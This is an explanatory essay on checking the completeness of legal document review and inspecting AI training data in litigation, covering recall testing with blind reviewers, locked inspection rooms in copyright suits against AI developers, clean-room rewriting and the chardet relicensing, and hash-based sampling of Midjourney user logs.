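The test starts when a party reasonably believes it has found substantially all the relevant documents. The party divides its collection into three piles: the documents it marked relevant, including any withheld as privileged; the documents that a person read and rejected; and the null set, which the model ranked too low for anyone to read.

The party draws 500 documents at random from the relevant pile, 500 from the rejected pile and 2,000 from the null set. It mixes them and removes anything that would show which pile a document came from or how anyone coded it before. A lawyer who knows the case then codes all 3,000.

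This blind reader works for the inspected party. The order calls for an attorney familiar with the case and the document requests, and allows one who took part in the original review. Blindness matters because a reader who knows a document came from the null set also knows that calling it relevant will lower the score. In *The eDiscovery Medicine Show* (2021), Grossman and Cormack compare lawyers who can see the labels while grading their own side's work to Clever Hans, a German horse that seemed to do arithmetic. A panel of experts found that Hans was reading cues from the questioner and failed when the questioner did not know the answer.

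When the coding is done, the party fills in a table with one row for each of the 3,000 documents, showing the pile it came from and its new code. The opponent and the special master receive the table, the recall calculation, and a copy of every relevant, non-privileged document in the sample that the party had not already found. They do not receive the documents that the blind reader called irrelevant.

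Grossman therefore gets the same package as the opponent. She helped set the test, and she decides what the result means if the parties disagree. The weak point is the blind reader. A reader who marked borderline documents irrelevant would raise the score, and neither Grossman nor the opponent would see those documents. The table offers a partial check, because a reader who is too strict will also reject documents that colleagues had marked relevant. If the reader rejected 200 of the 500 documents in that group, the opponent would have good reason to ask why.

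*Artificial Intelligence in Document Review* (Ahmadia, Reff and colleagues, 2026) also recommends a blind reading, followed by a second pass in which the reader sees the original codes, reconsiders any conflicts and logs the changes. Three of its five authors work for Relativity, which sells review software. The second pass would correct real mistakes, but it would also undo much of the benefit of blind reading. Every conflict in the null set is a relevant document that the review missed, and the reader could now recode it as not relevant. The log helps only if the opponent or a neutral can read it.

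### Working out recall

Under the order, the party estimates the number of relevant documents in each pile by multiplying the pile's size by the share of its sample that the blind reader called relevant. Recall is the estimate for the relevant pile divided by the sum of all three estimates.

Here is an invented example, with a collection of one million documents:

| Pile | Documents | Relevant in the sample | Estimated relevant |
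|---|---|---|---|
| Marked relevant | 100,000 | 450 of 500 | 90,000 |
| Read and rejected | 50,000 | 25 of 500 | 2,500 |
| Null set | 850,000 | 20 of 2,000 | 8,500 |

The review found 90,000 of the 101,000 relevant documents, so estimated recall is 89 percent. The documents marked relevant need their own sample because reviewers also mark some irrelevant documents as relevant. If the party had counted all 100,000 documents it marked relevant and ignored the relevant ones its reviewers wrongly rejected, it would have reported 92 percent.

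Most of the uncertainty comes from the null set, where each relevant document in the sample stands for 425 in the pile. A reader who happened to draw 12 relevant documents, or 31, would have reported a different recall for the same review:

| Relevant among the 2,000 from the null set | Estimated missed in the null set | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5,100 | 92 percent |
| 20 | 8,500 | 89 percent |
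| 31 | 13,200 | 85 percent |

These are roughly the ends of the 95 percent confidence interval for a sample with 20 relevant documents. Errors in either of the other two samples would move recall by only about one percentage point, so it makes sense to spend two thirds of the reading on the null set. The inspected party in this example has a comfortable margin, because recall would have fallen to 75 percent only if the reader had found about 65 relevant documents in the null set.

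The same sample is much less reassuring when there are fewer relevant documents to find. Suppose the review had found 9,000 relevant documents instead of 90,000, reviewers had wrongly rejected 250, and the reader again found 20 in the sample from the null set. Estimated recall would be 51 percent, and sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere from about 40 to 62 percent. Ahmadia and colleagues work through a similar case with half a million documents, about 2 percent of them relevant. The reader finds 10 relevant documents in a sample of 1,500, and estimated recall is 67 percent, with an interval from 41 to 83 percent. They attribute the wide interval to the scarcity of relevant documents, not to a fault in the sampling. The usual remedy is to read more documents.

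Grossman herself puts little faith in exact recall figures. She and Cormack wrote in 2021 that a sample of 2,400 gives only a coarse estimate, which may expose a major failure "but cannot guarantee success." They also regard 65 percent recall with 65 percent precision as a good result under research conditions, because experts disagree about which documents are relevant, and one expert graded by another scores about the same.

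The Broiler Chicken order describes recall of 70 to 80 percent, when an expert codes the documents blind, as consistent with an adequate review. Recall below that range does not automatically fail a review, and recall within or above it does not automatically pass one. The parties must also look at what the review missed, because a few emails between competitors about cutting supply could decide an antitrust case, while a hundred more copies of a routine price list would matter little. If the rejected pile and the null set still hold a substantial number of documents that are neither marginal nor duplicates, the party continues reviewing and repeats the test as needed.

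The formula covers only the documents left after the keyword filter, and the order treats the adequacy of that collection as already established. If the search terms in the invented example had kept only 70 percent of the relevant documents, the real total would be about 144,000 and real recall 62 percent, but the test result would still be 89 percent. The opponent's right to ask that some people's email skip the filter reduces this gap but does not close it.

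### Walgreen: a test designed to find the fault

In *BCBSM v. Walgreen*, health insurers are suing Walgreens over what it charged them for prescription drugs. Here the plaintiffs are the inspected party. Walgreens thought the 28 insurers who sued first had produced too few documents, and on May 2, 2023 the court appointed Grossman to resolve its complaints about their use of TAR and whose files they had searched.

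Walgreens wanted the insurers to answer a list of "gating questions" before any test. Grossman was reluctant to make them answer, because the questions touched on work product and nothing yet justified intruding on it. She preferred to collect some data first. She sent both sides the protocols from *Rio Tinto* and Broiler Chicken as models. The insurers liked parts of the Broiler Chicken protocol, while Walgreens preferred parts of the *Rio Tinto* one.

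Walgreens then drafted its own protocol. Grossman calculated that it would have required someone to review 86,072 documents just to confirm that there was a problem and try to locate it. She called the protocol unduly burdensome and told Walgreens it was premature, but she left open the possibility of making the insurers answer some of the questions later.

According to eDiscovery Today, Grossman's own Preliminary Diagnostic Protocol, issued on July 21, 2023, had three parts. The insurers had to answer 35 requests for information, mainly to show how common relevant documents were in their files. They had to draw eight random samples, 6,000 documents in all, and have subject-matter experts code them blind. Someone also had to swear, under penalty of perjury, that the experts had worked blind and that the answers were accurate and complete. Grossman calculated recall herself, whereas the Broiler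 Chicken order leaves that to the inspected party.

A single random sample of all the documents can show whether there was a problem, but the protocol also had to show where, which takes separate samples. If the pile the reviewers rejected contains many relevant documents, the fault lies with the reviewers or their instructions. If the null set contains many, somebody stopped too early or trained the model badly. The insurers could then fix only the stage that failed.

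The results were very bad. eDiscovery Today's *Remediation Protocol Devised by Special Master to Supplement Plaintiff Productions* gives the recall for all the insurers together:

| Documents tested | Recall |
|---|---|
| Original collection, as of August 22, 2022 | 11.3 percent |
| Original collection, after that date | 23.2 percent |
| Supplemental collection | 21.5 percent |
| Both collections combined | 22.8 percent |

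The combined figure implies that the insurers missed more than three relevant documents for every one they found. Sampling error could hardly explain such a wide gap between their recall and the usual 70 to 80 percent. The figure is more convincing because the insurers' own experts did the coding. A company's lawyers have no reason to exaggerate how much their side missed, so a very low score from them is stronger evidence than a good score would have been.

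The insurers agreed to a repair, and Grossman set out the steps in an order on January 5, 2024. Walgreens's side would code the same 6,000 sample documents, also blind, along with up to 300 random documents from each of 13 more people whose files the insurers had agreed to search. The insurers' vendor would provide a secure workspace for this and then update the existing model using only Walgreens's codes. Next, the vendor would rank everything the insurers had not produced and show Walgreens the top 100,000 documents, except those caught by a privilege filter. Walgreens would have nine weeks to code them, and the insurers would produce whatever it marked relevant, after checking for privilege. If too much still seemed to be missing, more rounds would follow, and then a final validation test.

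Biomet had refused even to tell its opponents which of the documents they already held came from its seed set. The insurers, by contrast, agreed to let Walgreens read a large number of their unproduced documents, many of them presumably irrelevant, and train the model on its own view of relevance, though with recall of 23 percent on record they would have had trouble persuading a judge to leave the matter to them. The arrangement also gives Walgreens a reason to be sensible, because it has to read the 100,000 documents itself.

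### Diisocyanates: judging the method before the search

Grossman tested productions that already existed, but another special master, the retired magistrate judge James Francis, had to decide whether a search would be good enough before most of it had happened. His case concerns an alleged conspiracy to restrict the supply of two chemicals used to make polyurethane foam. The five defendants, which include BASF and Dow, had collected more than 10 million documents. Each side asked the court to approve its own search terms and method for running and checking TAR.

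After mediation failed in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, Francis (2021) recommended that the court reject both requests. The defendants planned to filter their documents by search term, use a continuously learning model on the rest, and stop once estimated recall reached 70 percent. They would then sample only the part of the null set that had matched the search terms.

Francis used an example from Grossman, the plaintiffs' expert, to show what was wrong with that. A company collects a million documents, 100,000 of them relevant. Its search terms leave 400,000 documents, 70,000 of them relevant. TAR finds 49,000 of those, so the company reports recall of 70 percent, but it has produced only 49 percent of the relevant documents it collected. The Broiler Chicken formula also doesn't count relevant documents that the search terms exclude.

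The other flaw was that the defendants ignored information their software would produce anyway. The last batches that a continuously learning model sends to reviewers give an idea of what lies just beyond the stopping point. The company has little reason to go on if those batches contain only routine invoices, but it should keep reading if they contain important evidence. Francis thought it unreasonable to have this tool and not use it, and he liked that it lets the opponent learn something about completeness without seeing irrelevant documents.

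Francis was also unimpressed by the defendants' search terms, which they had not systematically tested for missed documents. The defendants wanted the phrase "in person" to count only in documents that also named a competitor. He pointed out that people arranging an illegal meeting are at least as likely to write that they are seeing "Joe" as to name the competitor.

But he thought the plaintiffs' plan went too far as well. It added documents that the search terms had excluded to those sampled in the Broiler Chicken design, for a blind sample of 5,000. He did not object to that addition, but he did object to scoring the human reviewers' mistakes, which courts had generally not required. A court could allow for those mistakes by asking for slightly higher recall, perhaps 72 or 75 percent instead of 70. He also thought it arbitrary to make the defendants continue reviewing until relevant documents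 fell to between 5 and 10 percent of the last two batches. The defendants had a right to choose any reasonable method, and he would not take that choice away while they might still find one.

So Francis thought part of the Broiler Chicken test went beyond what the law requires. The two positions are compatible, because the Broiler Chicken parties had agreed to much of their procedure, while Francis was deciding what a court could impose on a party that objected. His adjustment is rough, though. In the invented example, leaving out the reviewers' mistakes adds about three points to recall, but it could add far more for a team that often misjudges documents, and nobody can choose the right allowance without measuring the mistakes.

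The defendants did not contest the report and adopted a compromise that Francis had suggested during the mediation. They would use their own search terms but measure recall over the whole collection, including documents the terms excluded. At the end they would tell the plaintiffs how they had calculated recall and which documents in the last two batches were relevant. The court ordered them to go ahead. When the plaintiffs tried to reopen the argument over search terms, Francis (2022), in *In re Diisocyanates Antitrust Litigation*, replied that "[t]hat ship has sailed". He agreed with the defendants that the arrangement gave them a strong incentive to avoid narrow terms, because they would bear the consequences of an inadequate search.

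In October 2022, Francis was judging the defendants' results. According to eDiscovery Today's *Special Master Recommends that Defendants Ordered to Resume TAR Process* (2022), the defendants reported recall of between 74 and 89 percent. Grossman, again for the plaintiffs, called the estimates "overly rosy" because nobody had coded the samples blind and because qualified reviewers disagree about the same document roughly 30 percent of the time. Francis found the search terms adequate. But three defendants had stopped their review while 15, 18 and 19 percent of the documents in their last batches were still relevant, and some of those relevant documents concerned customer complaints about prices and communications between competitors.

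He recommended that the three defendants resume review, and that they could presumptively stop once the last two batches were no more than 10 percent relevant. This is close to the rule he had called arbitrary a year earlier, although now either side could argue for an earlier or later stop. The plaintiffs had lost the argument about method, but they got much of what they wanted once there were results to examine. He recommended more review even though the three defendants' recall was above 70 percent, which is consistent with the Broiler Chicken order's warning against relying on recall alone.

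### Whether the rules allow it

Weiner and Backhouse (2019), in *"Transparency," "Discovery-on-Discovery" Type Disclosures, and Party-Opponent Validation in eDiscovery*, argue that nobody should use the Broiler Chicken order as a precedent. Both are lawyers at Littler, a large employment law firm, and Weiner has been a special master. They object to lawyers citing the order as something every litigant must follow, but they do not criticise it in its own case, where the stakes were enormous and the parties had negotiated much of the procedure.

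Their argument starts from the text of the rules, which never mention "transparency". Rule 26(g) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires a lawyer to sign a discovery response after a "reasonable inquiry", but it does not require her to prove to her opponent that the inquiry was reasonable. Normally the opponent must point to a specific deficiency before a court looks into how the other side searched. The Broiler Chicken order reverses this sequence by having parties describe their methods before anything has gone wrong. The party that produces the documents also pays for the work and knows its own systems, and if it has many lawsuits, a concession in one may spread to others. Litigation over method also costs money, and they cite a 2013 article by Francis, written long before Diisocyanates, about a judge who spent two full days on a dispute over a search method.

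They overstate the adversary's role in the Broiler Chicken test when they write that "your adversary determines when your review is complete." The parties try to agree, Grossman decides if they cannot, and either side can go to the judge.

The main reply also comes from Rule 26(g). A lawyer who has seen only a fraction of a million documents cannot honestly sign for the result unless someone has checked the rest. In *City of Rockford v. Mallinckrodt ARD Inc* (2018), the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of Illinois applied this reasoning to a company that was searching by keyword. The plaintiffs wanted the company to read a random sample of the null set, the documents that matched no search term. The company said this would be expensive but offered no evidence. The judge held that the sampling was part of a reasonable inquiry under the rule, and proportionate in a case with so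 much money at stake. Francis drew a similar duty from the rule in 2021, writing that a party may choose its own method only if the method is reasonable, and that a reasonable search of hundreds of thousands of documents includes checking the result.

This is a good answer to the claim that the rules never require a test, but it gives less support to the rest of the Broiler Chicken order. The *Rockford* judge ordered the company to sample its own null set and hand over any relevant documents it found. He did not make it describe its software or submit to a blind expert, and a party can have a duty to check its own work without having to let an opponent check it. Weiner and Backhouse have a stronger argument on that point, and the judge who refused the LinkedIn plaintiffs their metrics in 2026 took much the same view, as Arnold & Porter reported.

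Parties can still agree on an outside check, and they may not need a neutral to run it. In *In re Valsartan, Losartan, and Irbesartan Products Liability Litigation*, a New Jersey federal case about blood-pressure drugs, the drug maker Teva agreed in December 2020 to let the plaintiffs audit its review without a special master. The plaintiffs could choose 5,000 documents to check, of which at least 1,000 had to be a random sample of what the model had excluded. They could use the rest to test their own suspicions by running a search of their choosing through the excluded documents. Teva coded the sample blind and certified that under oath. The plaintiffs received the whole sample, including the irrelevant documents, and could challenge how Teva had coded any of them.

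That is a stronger check on the blind reader than Broiler Chicken provides, but it required Teva to show its opponents irrelevant documents that it would normally have withheld. A special master becomes useful when a party refuses to share such documents. If the parties or the judge gave her access, she could read the disputed documents and report only whether the coding was sound.

*Walgreen* also suggests a way around the rule that an opponent must find a specific deficiency before it may ask how the other side searched. Walgreens could not have known that recall was 23 percent, because the evidence was in the insurers' files. Grossman ordered a test about a fourteenth the size of the one Walgreens wanted, without first making Walgreens prove a deficiency or the insurers explain their methods. The result justified everything that followed. Had recall come out at 80 percent, the insurers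 would have coded 6,000 documents and answered 35 requests unnecessarily, and Walgreens would have had little left to complain about. One case cannot show how often such a test would find a failure, particularly a case in which the opponent was already suspicious enough to get a special master appointed.

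## Locked inspection rooms and clean-room rewriting

A special master reads documents in place of the checking party. In the copyright suits against AI developers, however, the checking party's own lawyers and experts usually do the reading, often in a locked room run by the developer, which treats its training data as a trade secret. They want to know whether the developer trained a model on their clients' books, articles or songs.

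Some lawyers call the locked inspection room, which keeps information from getting out, a clean room. Programmers use that name for a different practice, in which a company building its own version of a rival's software keeps its programmers from ever seeing the original. The company can later point to that separation as proof that they did not copy.

### OpenAI's rules for visitors

In September 2024, authors suing OpenAI over its use of their books, including Sarah Silverman and Paul Tremblay, agreed with the company on how their side could inspect its training data. A magistrate judge soon adopted the agreement (Law360, *Order Lays Out Security Details For ChatGPT Discovery*, 2024). According to Futurism, OpenAI had never let an outsider see the data before. In February 2025, Anthropic accepted similar rules, some nearly word for word, in a suit by three other authors. The *Joint Stipulation*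 (2025), which Gillotte and Nath signed for the two sides, sets out those rules in detail.

The inspection of OpenAI's training data takes place at its San Francisco office, according to Advanced Television's *OpenAI has to open training data* (2024). Anthropic offered inspection at its own offices or another secure site of its choosing, from nine to five on business days, and wanted five business days' notice of each inspection after the first day. Such terms keep the data under the company's control and let it know when its opponents are working and for how long.

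The data is on a secured computer with no network connection, and visitors cannot bring in their own electronic devices. These rules make it hard to send the data out, but they also separate the experts from their usual tools. Anthropic agreed to install Python with four common packages for handling data and text, to supply a directory of the training data, and to add other search tools on reasonable request. The experts could supply their own software if they paid for it and handed it over five days ahead, but Anthropic could object. A company that sees its opponent's search software in advance can guess a good deal about what the opponent is looking for.

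Everyone who enters OpenAI's room must show identification and sign a visitors' log and a non-disclosure agreement. Anthropic also wanted each person's name three days before the first visit, and its log records when people come and go. If the data leaks, the log helps identify who might be responsible. The rules for source code can be stricter. In the New York suits against OpenAI, the *Proposed Modified Stipulated Protective Order* (2025) limits access to outside lawyers and at most three outside experts.

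Visitors to OpenAI's room may take notes by hand or on a computer the company provides, but they may not copy training data into them. In Anthropic's version, an expert may write down which files, or kinds of files, she found. At the end of each day she can copy her notes onto a drive while Anthropic supervises, though the company's lawyers are not supposed to read them. Anthropic may watch an inspection only from outside the room, and only to make sure nobody is recording or copying the data.

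A complete ban on copies would make the inspection nearly useless, because an expert has to show a court what she found. Under Anthropic's rules, she saves the passages she wants in a folder, with file names and line numbers. Anthropic then has five business days to produce electronic copies or object that the request is excessive or unjustified. If the two sides cannot settle an objection, a judge decides. Anthropic therefore learns which passages its opponent thinks are useful. *Sporck v. Peil* protected that kind of selection, but here the checking party has to reveal its selection to get its evidence.

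None of these rules ensures that the computer holds everything the developer used for training. Anthropic and the authors agreed only to discuss in good faith what the company would make available. The parties in the OpenAI case disputed the scope in January 2025, when the authors asked for a full copy of English Colang, a dataset OpenAI had used to train GPT-4. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Provide Training Dataset to Authors in Suit* (2025), it contained web pages that the authors thought very likely to include their work. OpenAI offered only the documents of 20,000 words or more, which would have included a whole novel but left out most single chapters pasted onto a web page.

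Magistrate Judge Robert Illman ordered OpenAI to produce the whole dataset. Debevoise's *AI Discovery Battles Heat Up* (2025), a law firm's account, adds that he sealed the dataset's size and technical details and told the parties to file an updated security protocol under seal. So a court may let training data leave the developer's building if it thinks the inspecting party needs all of it and can keep it safe.

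### Searches lost on the other side's machine

The New York Times and the Daily News, which are also suing OpenAI, searched the data on two virtual machines (computers simulated in software on a larger machine) that the company had set up for them. Between the start of November 2024 and around November 20, when the publishers complained to the judge, their lawyers and experts spent more than 150 hours searching, according to Austin (2024).

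On November 14, OpenAI's engineers erased all the publishers' programs and search results on one of the two machines. The publishers' letter, quoted in MediaPost's *AI Data Wipe*, did not accuse OpenAI of doing it on purpose. OpenAI recovered most of the data, but the publishers complained that the recovered files had lost their original names and folders, which they needed to work out where their articles had turned up. OpenAI disputed this, and according to Mealey's *OpenAI Disputes Claim It Ruined News Plaintiffs AI Search Results* (2024), the two sides argued over whether it had deleted the evidence or only reformatted it in a way that let the publishers run their searches again.

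Even by OpenAI's account, the publishers had to redo work because they had stored it on a machine OpenAI controlled. Rerunning a search takes time and money, but it gives the same answer if the training data has not changed. If the data had changed, the publishers might never have known. OpenAI could have let them check by sending a hash of the dataset on the first day.

The parties could also have agreed to let the publishers leave each evening with their search programs and a list of matching file names. The programs contain no training data, and the list reveals little more than Anthropic's rules allow an expert to write in her notes. Alternatively, a neutral third party could run the machine, though a developer would then have to trust someone else's security.

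### Udio and the secret number

The three largest record companies sued Udio, which makes an AI music generator, in June 2024, and the two sides could not agree on a confidentiality order or on how to exchange electronic evidence. That December Judge Alvin Hellerstein appointed a special master, James Francis, the retired magistrate judge who had filled the same role in Diisocyanates. According to Michael Berman's *Court Appointed a Special Master to Negotiate ESI Protocol*, Francis was to help the parties negotiate the protocol for electronic evidence, help them settle, and help in any other way that would speed up the case. The two sides split his fee of $950 an hour equally.

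Francis had a different job here, because Hellerstein's order said that he was not there to resolve disputed questions of fact or law. He could also speak privately with each side's lawyers, which Grossman could not freely do in *Rio Tinto*. The difference makes sense because a party gains no unfair advantage by telling a mediator its real worries in private if the mediator has no power to rule.

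An agreed protocol for inspecting the training data, signed by Judge Hellerstein, followed in March 2025 (Chat GPT Is Eating the World, *Judge Hellerstein order re stipulated training data inspection protocol*). According to Udio's (2026) summary in a later court filing, only the other side's lawyers and experts could see the data, in a secure room on designated computers without internet access. With limited exceptions, no copies could leave the room.

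Experts for the record companies, rather than a neutral party, searched the data and checked the recordings they found with Audible Magic, a music-recognition service. By May 2026 Universal and Warner had settled, and Sony asked to add 30,442 recordings to the 333 in the case. US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each wilfully infringed work, so Udio's maximum exposure would have risen from about $50 million to $4.6 billion.

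Hellerstein refused at the end of June. According to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge denies Sony Music bid to add over 30,000 recordings* (2026), he thought that adding so many works near the end of document discovery would create much more evidence to review and change the nature of the case. Sony has since brought a second suit over 30,117 recordings. The inspection turned up far more than Sony could have found from outside, but the results came more than a year after the protocol, too late for the first case. Parties negotiating a right to inspect should agree on the starting date as well as the rules of the room.

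Sony's papers also mentioned the total number of audio files Udio had allegedly used. Udio asked to keep that one figure, which it called the "Training Data Number", out of the public record. Its chief executive, Sanchez (2026), swore that the size of a training set reveals choices about how to design and build a product. A rival could compare its own collection with Udio's and work out how many files a competitive music generator needs, without paying for the research. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Suno seeks impoundment of total number of audio files* (2026) describes a similar request in Massachusetts by Udio's competitor Suno, and a journalist's opposition to it.

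Sony Music's *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Udio's Motion* (2026) argues that a single total reveals nothing about how Udio built its model. It also argues that the figure matters to the public because the scale of the copying bears on Udio's fair use defence, and that a confidentiality order between the parties does not entitle anyone to seal a court filing. Hellerstein had granted Udio's request, but he withdrew that order on June 3 so that both sides could argue the question, according to Music Business Worldwide's *Judge vacates order that sealed Udio's 'confidential' data* (2026).

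Udio's worry is reasonable, and Illman had accepted a similar one when he sealed the size of English Colang. A company deciding whether to license one million songs or ten million would want to know how many had been enough for a competitor. But the count alone leaves out the length and quality of the recordings, how many were duplicates, and how much computing power Udio used on them, so the company would learn less than Sanchez suggests. Sony's case for putting the number in a public complaint seems stronger than Udio's case for hiding it.

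Either way, the rules of the room had not kept the number inside it. Sony's experts derived the total by examining the data, and a ban on copying protects only the files themselves. An expert can still leave with anything she can count or summarise, and only the confidentiality order limits what she does with it. Developers who want to protect a total would have to negotiate over which statistics the experts may compute, which could also stop the experts from finding what they are looking for. Even outside the room, Sony and Udio have needed help to agree on what to share. They hired a neutral statistician for the sampling of users' prompts and outputs, according to Bot Mutiny's *Udio Must Give Sony a Sample of Its Prompt Logs* (2026).

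### The expert who knew too much

In *Andersen v. Stability AI*, artists are suing companies that make image generators. The artists wanted Ben Zhao, a computer scientist at the University of Chicago, as an expert. Zhao leads the project behind Glaze and Nightshade. Glaze subtly changes a digital artwork so that a model cannot imitate the artist's style. Nightshade alters images so that models trained on enough of them make mistakes, such as drawing a leather purse when a user asks for a cow. The companies did not want to show Zhao their source code or training data.

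Magistrate Judge Lisa Cisneros of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California sided with the companies on July 14, 2025, in *Order Granting Defendants' Request Regarding Disclosure to Dr. Zhao*. The confidentiality order required the companies to show that the risk of harm from disclosure outweighed the artists' need for it. The artists argued that Zhao was not a competitor because he is a grant-funded academic who does not sell to the companies' customers. Cisneros held that he was in "functional competition" with the companies because his tools make their products less reliable.

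She believed Zhao's sworn statement that Glaze and Nightshade were essentially finished and that seeing the training data would not help him develop them. But he had not agreed to stop making similar tools during the case. She worried that he could not separate what he read from the rest of what he knew, and that it might influence his later work even if he tried to prevent that. She did not suggest that he would misuse anything deliberately.

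The artists then had to show that nobody else could do the job, but failed to. The companies pointed to hundreds of researchers who had published papers on image generation. One of Zhao's former students, Emily Wenger, was already an expert in a similar suit against Google, over Google's objections. In August, District Judge William Orrick upheld the ruling in the same court's *Order Denying Relief from Pretrial Order of Magistrate Judge* (2025). He acknowledged that no earlier case had dealt with an expert quite like Zhao, and that the decision "expands" the idea of a competitor. Zhao could still testify for the artists, but without seeing the companies' most confidential material.

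On these facts the decision is easy to defend, partly because Zhao could have offered to pause that line of research and did not, but the principle is more worrying. People who study how to make a system fail are often the most likely to notice what its owner has done wrong, and they are usually unwilling to give up their research for one inspection. If a developer can exclude them, it gains some influence over who checks it, and it will prefer people who pose less of a threat. Neutrals have a similar problem, as Grossman's appointment in *Rio Tinto* showed.

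A temporary restriction may be the most practical answer. The expert would promise not to work on tools aimed at the developer's models during the case and for an agreed time afterwards. The promise would have to be narrow enough for a serious researcher to accept.

### How a clean room proves that nobody copied

Programmers invented clean-room rewriting because people cannot unlearn what they have read, which is also Cisneros's concern. Copyright protects the way a program is written but not what it does, and it does not stop someone else from independently writing something similar. An owner who has no direct proof of copying will usually argue that the programmer had access to the original and that the two programs look alike. That argument fails if the programmer never had access.

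Clean-room rewriting needs two teams. One studies the original and writes a specification of what the software does. For a program that identifies the character encoding of a text file, the specification might include the rule that a file starting with the bytes EF BB BF is in UTF-8. The specification should contain none of the original's code, nor its variable names or internal organisation unless another program depends on them. A lawyer usually checks this. The second team, whose members have not seen the original, then writes new code from the specification alone. It sends any questions in writing, and the lawyer checks the answers before passing them on.

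The best-known example of clean-room rewriting dates from 1982, when Compaq copied the IBM BIOS, the built-in software that starts a personal computer. *Can coding agents relicense open source through a "clean room" implementation* (Willison, 2026) describes how one team of engineers worked out a specification and another built a new version from it. IBM had printed the BIOS code in a technical manual that anyone could buy, so Compaq needed programmers who had never read the manual.

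To prove the separation later, a company needs a record of everything that passed between the teams, including every dated version of the specification and every question and answer, along with logs of who opened which files. Keeping the second team's drafts also helps, because abandoned approaches suggest that people were solving the problem themselves. These records begin when the project starts, so the company has only a programmer's signed statement about what she read before then, and a lawyer can question her about it under oath.

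### Chardet

A coding agent, an AI system that writes and tests software by itself, can now do in hours what took weeks or months in projects like Compaq's. The first big public test of the method came in March 2026 with chardet, a widely used Python library that guesses the character encoding of text. Mark Pilgrim released it in 2006 under the LGPL, a licence that lets anyone use the code but requires modified versions to keep the same licence. Pilgrim later withdrew from the internet, and Dan Blanchard has maintained the library since 2012.

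Blanchard had wanted for years to change the licence, which had kept chardet out of the standard library that comes with Python. His version 7.0.0 was a complete rewrite, made with Anthropic's Claude and released under the much more permissive MIT licence. Pilgrim reappeared within days and argued that Blanchard had no right to change the licence, because anyone who had worked on the old code for so long could not claim a clean-room rewrite.

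Blanchard agreed that there had been no clean room. He argued that separation is only a way to ensure that new code does not derive from old code, and that he could show directly that his did not. He had compared the versions with JPlag, a plagiarism detector. It reduces programs to sequences of basic elements, such as loops and assignments, and looks for shared runs, so renaming variables does not hide copying. The new version had at most 1.29 percent similarity to the previous release, while other pairs of releases scored mostly between 80 and 93 percent. He had also started with an empty folder, told Claude not to base anything on LGPL code, and published the plans that Claude worked from.

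These are good records, but they do not settle the question. Corbet (2026), in *The relicensing of chardet*, points out that an AI model can easily rewrite a program in another style, which a detector would then classify as new. If a model translated chardet into Lisp, a very different programming language, the similarity would be low, but most people would still call the result a derivative of the original. Willison also found in the published plans that Claude had looked at one of the old files, a list of character sets and their properties, so starting in an empty folder did not fully isolate it from the old code. This probably matters little, since much of such a list is plain fact.

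Lawyers have judged Blanchard less harshly than Pilgrim did. Richard Fontana, who helped write the current version of the LGPL, saw no basis for requiring the new release to use it, since nobody had identified any protected material that survived from the old code. In *The Chardet Controversy*, the open-source lawyer Meeker says Fontana is probably right and calls the rewrite one of the more conscientious she has seen. Fontana and Pilgrim were answering different questions. If the new code contains nothing protected from the old, Blanchard may be within his rights however he produced it. But a clean room is supposed to let a company prove the absence of protected material without a line-by-line argument, and Blanchard could not do so.

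### A model that may have read the original

Meeker suggests that AI can help with clean rooms by acting as a neutral intermediary between the person who knows the original and the new code. That would work only if the model did not know the original either. Chardet has been public for twenty years, and Willison and Corbet both think Claude's training data almost certainly included it. Claude would then be in the position of a Compaq programmer who had read IBM's manual. Telling it not to use LGPL code would not remove that knowledge, and unlike a programmer, it could not testify under oath about what it knew.

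Blanchard could test for memorised text by giving the model the opening lines of an old chardet file and checking whether it continues word for word. An exact continuation would be strong evidence that the model was trained on the file. Without one, the model may still have learned the file's structure, or may reproduce the text when prompted differently.

Proving that a model had never seen chardet would require searching its training data, which developers keep in locked rooms. This would be much harder than Sony's search, where each recording found proved Sony's point whatever else the data contained. The search for chardet would have to cover all the data and catch copies that people have modified or pasted into other projects, and it could not prove chardet's absence if the developer left out a dataset.

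Random sampling would not help much. If an expert drew 3,000 of ten million code files and found no trace of chardet, nearly 10,000 of the files could still plausibly contain some of it. A model can learn a library from far fewer. The expert would need to search every file, first for exact copies and then for near copies.

A developer could avoid the search by training a coding model only on a fixed list of files that leaves out the original, and by publishing a hash of the list before anyone used the model. It would still have to convince people that it had trained on nothing else. For a library as widespread as chardet, the developer would also have to find and remove every copy. Leaving out all code under the LGPL and similar licences might make the model worse at programming.

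It is much easier to prove that a rewrite was independent when the original was never public. If a company rewrites a rival's unpublished software, it can give the agent only the specification, and the original code is unlikely to be in the model's training data. The agent's session log can also list every file it opened and every instruction it received, a more complete record than Compaq could have kept of what its engineers read and said to each other.

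## Samples the other side can recompute: Disney v. Midjourney

Companies that run AI services keep logs of their users' requests and the outputs. These logs become evidence when a copyright owner claims that a service produced copies of its work, but they hold millions or billions of records, most of them irrelevant and many private. The owner usually has to accept a sample drawn by the company, which has a stake in what the sample contains.

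In June 2025 Disney and Universal sued Midjourney, which generates images and videos from written prompts. Warner Bros. filed its own suit, and the court combined the two cases. The studios say Midjourney trained its models on their work and lets subscribers generate the studios' characters. In August 2026 the two sides agreed on a way to sample subscribers' records. The studios can largely check the sampling on their own computers, so no neutral party has to draw the sample or vouch for it. Kelly Twigger goes through the terms clause by clause in *When Gen AI Outputs are the Evidence*, an episode of her podcast for litigators.

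### How Midjourney draws the sample

Midjourney stores each prompt and the files it produced as one "job" with its own identifier. Subscribers can work publicly or in a private "stealth mode". Magistrate Judge Joel Richlin approved one order for public jobs and another for stealth jobs, both using the same sampling method.

The parties first agreed on keywords for each character or group of characters. Midjourney searches its database for those words, and the matching jobs form that character's "bucket". It samples each bucket separately because infringement is a separate question for each character, and a single overall sample might contain only a few jobs for a minor character. Since the keywords are part of the order, Midjourney cannot drop one after seeing unfavorable results.

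Midjourney then removes duplicates, but only records that share an identifier. If 10,000 subscribers type the same prompt, the bucket keeps 10,000 jobs. Midjourney could have reported far fewer jobs if it had been allowed to merge identical prompts. A picture of Iron Man with Thor counts in both characters' buckets.

Next, Midjourney runs each job's identifier through a hash function called SHA-256, which gives the same output for the same input, whoever runs it. The letters "abc", for example, always produce a 64-character string beginning ba7816bf. These strings are numbers written in base 16, so Midjourney can sort the jobs in each bucket by hash. It then hands over the 385 with the lowest hashes. What a subscriber asked for has no effect on the job's hash, so the 385 are in effect a random sample. Midjourney cannot repeat the draw until it gets a sample it likes, because every run picks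 the same jobs.

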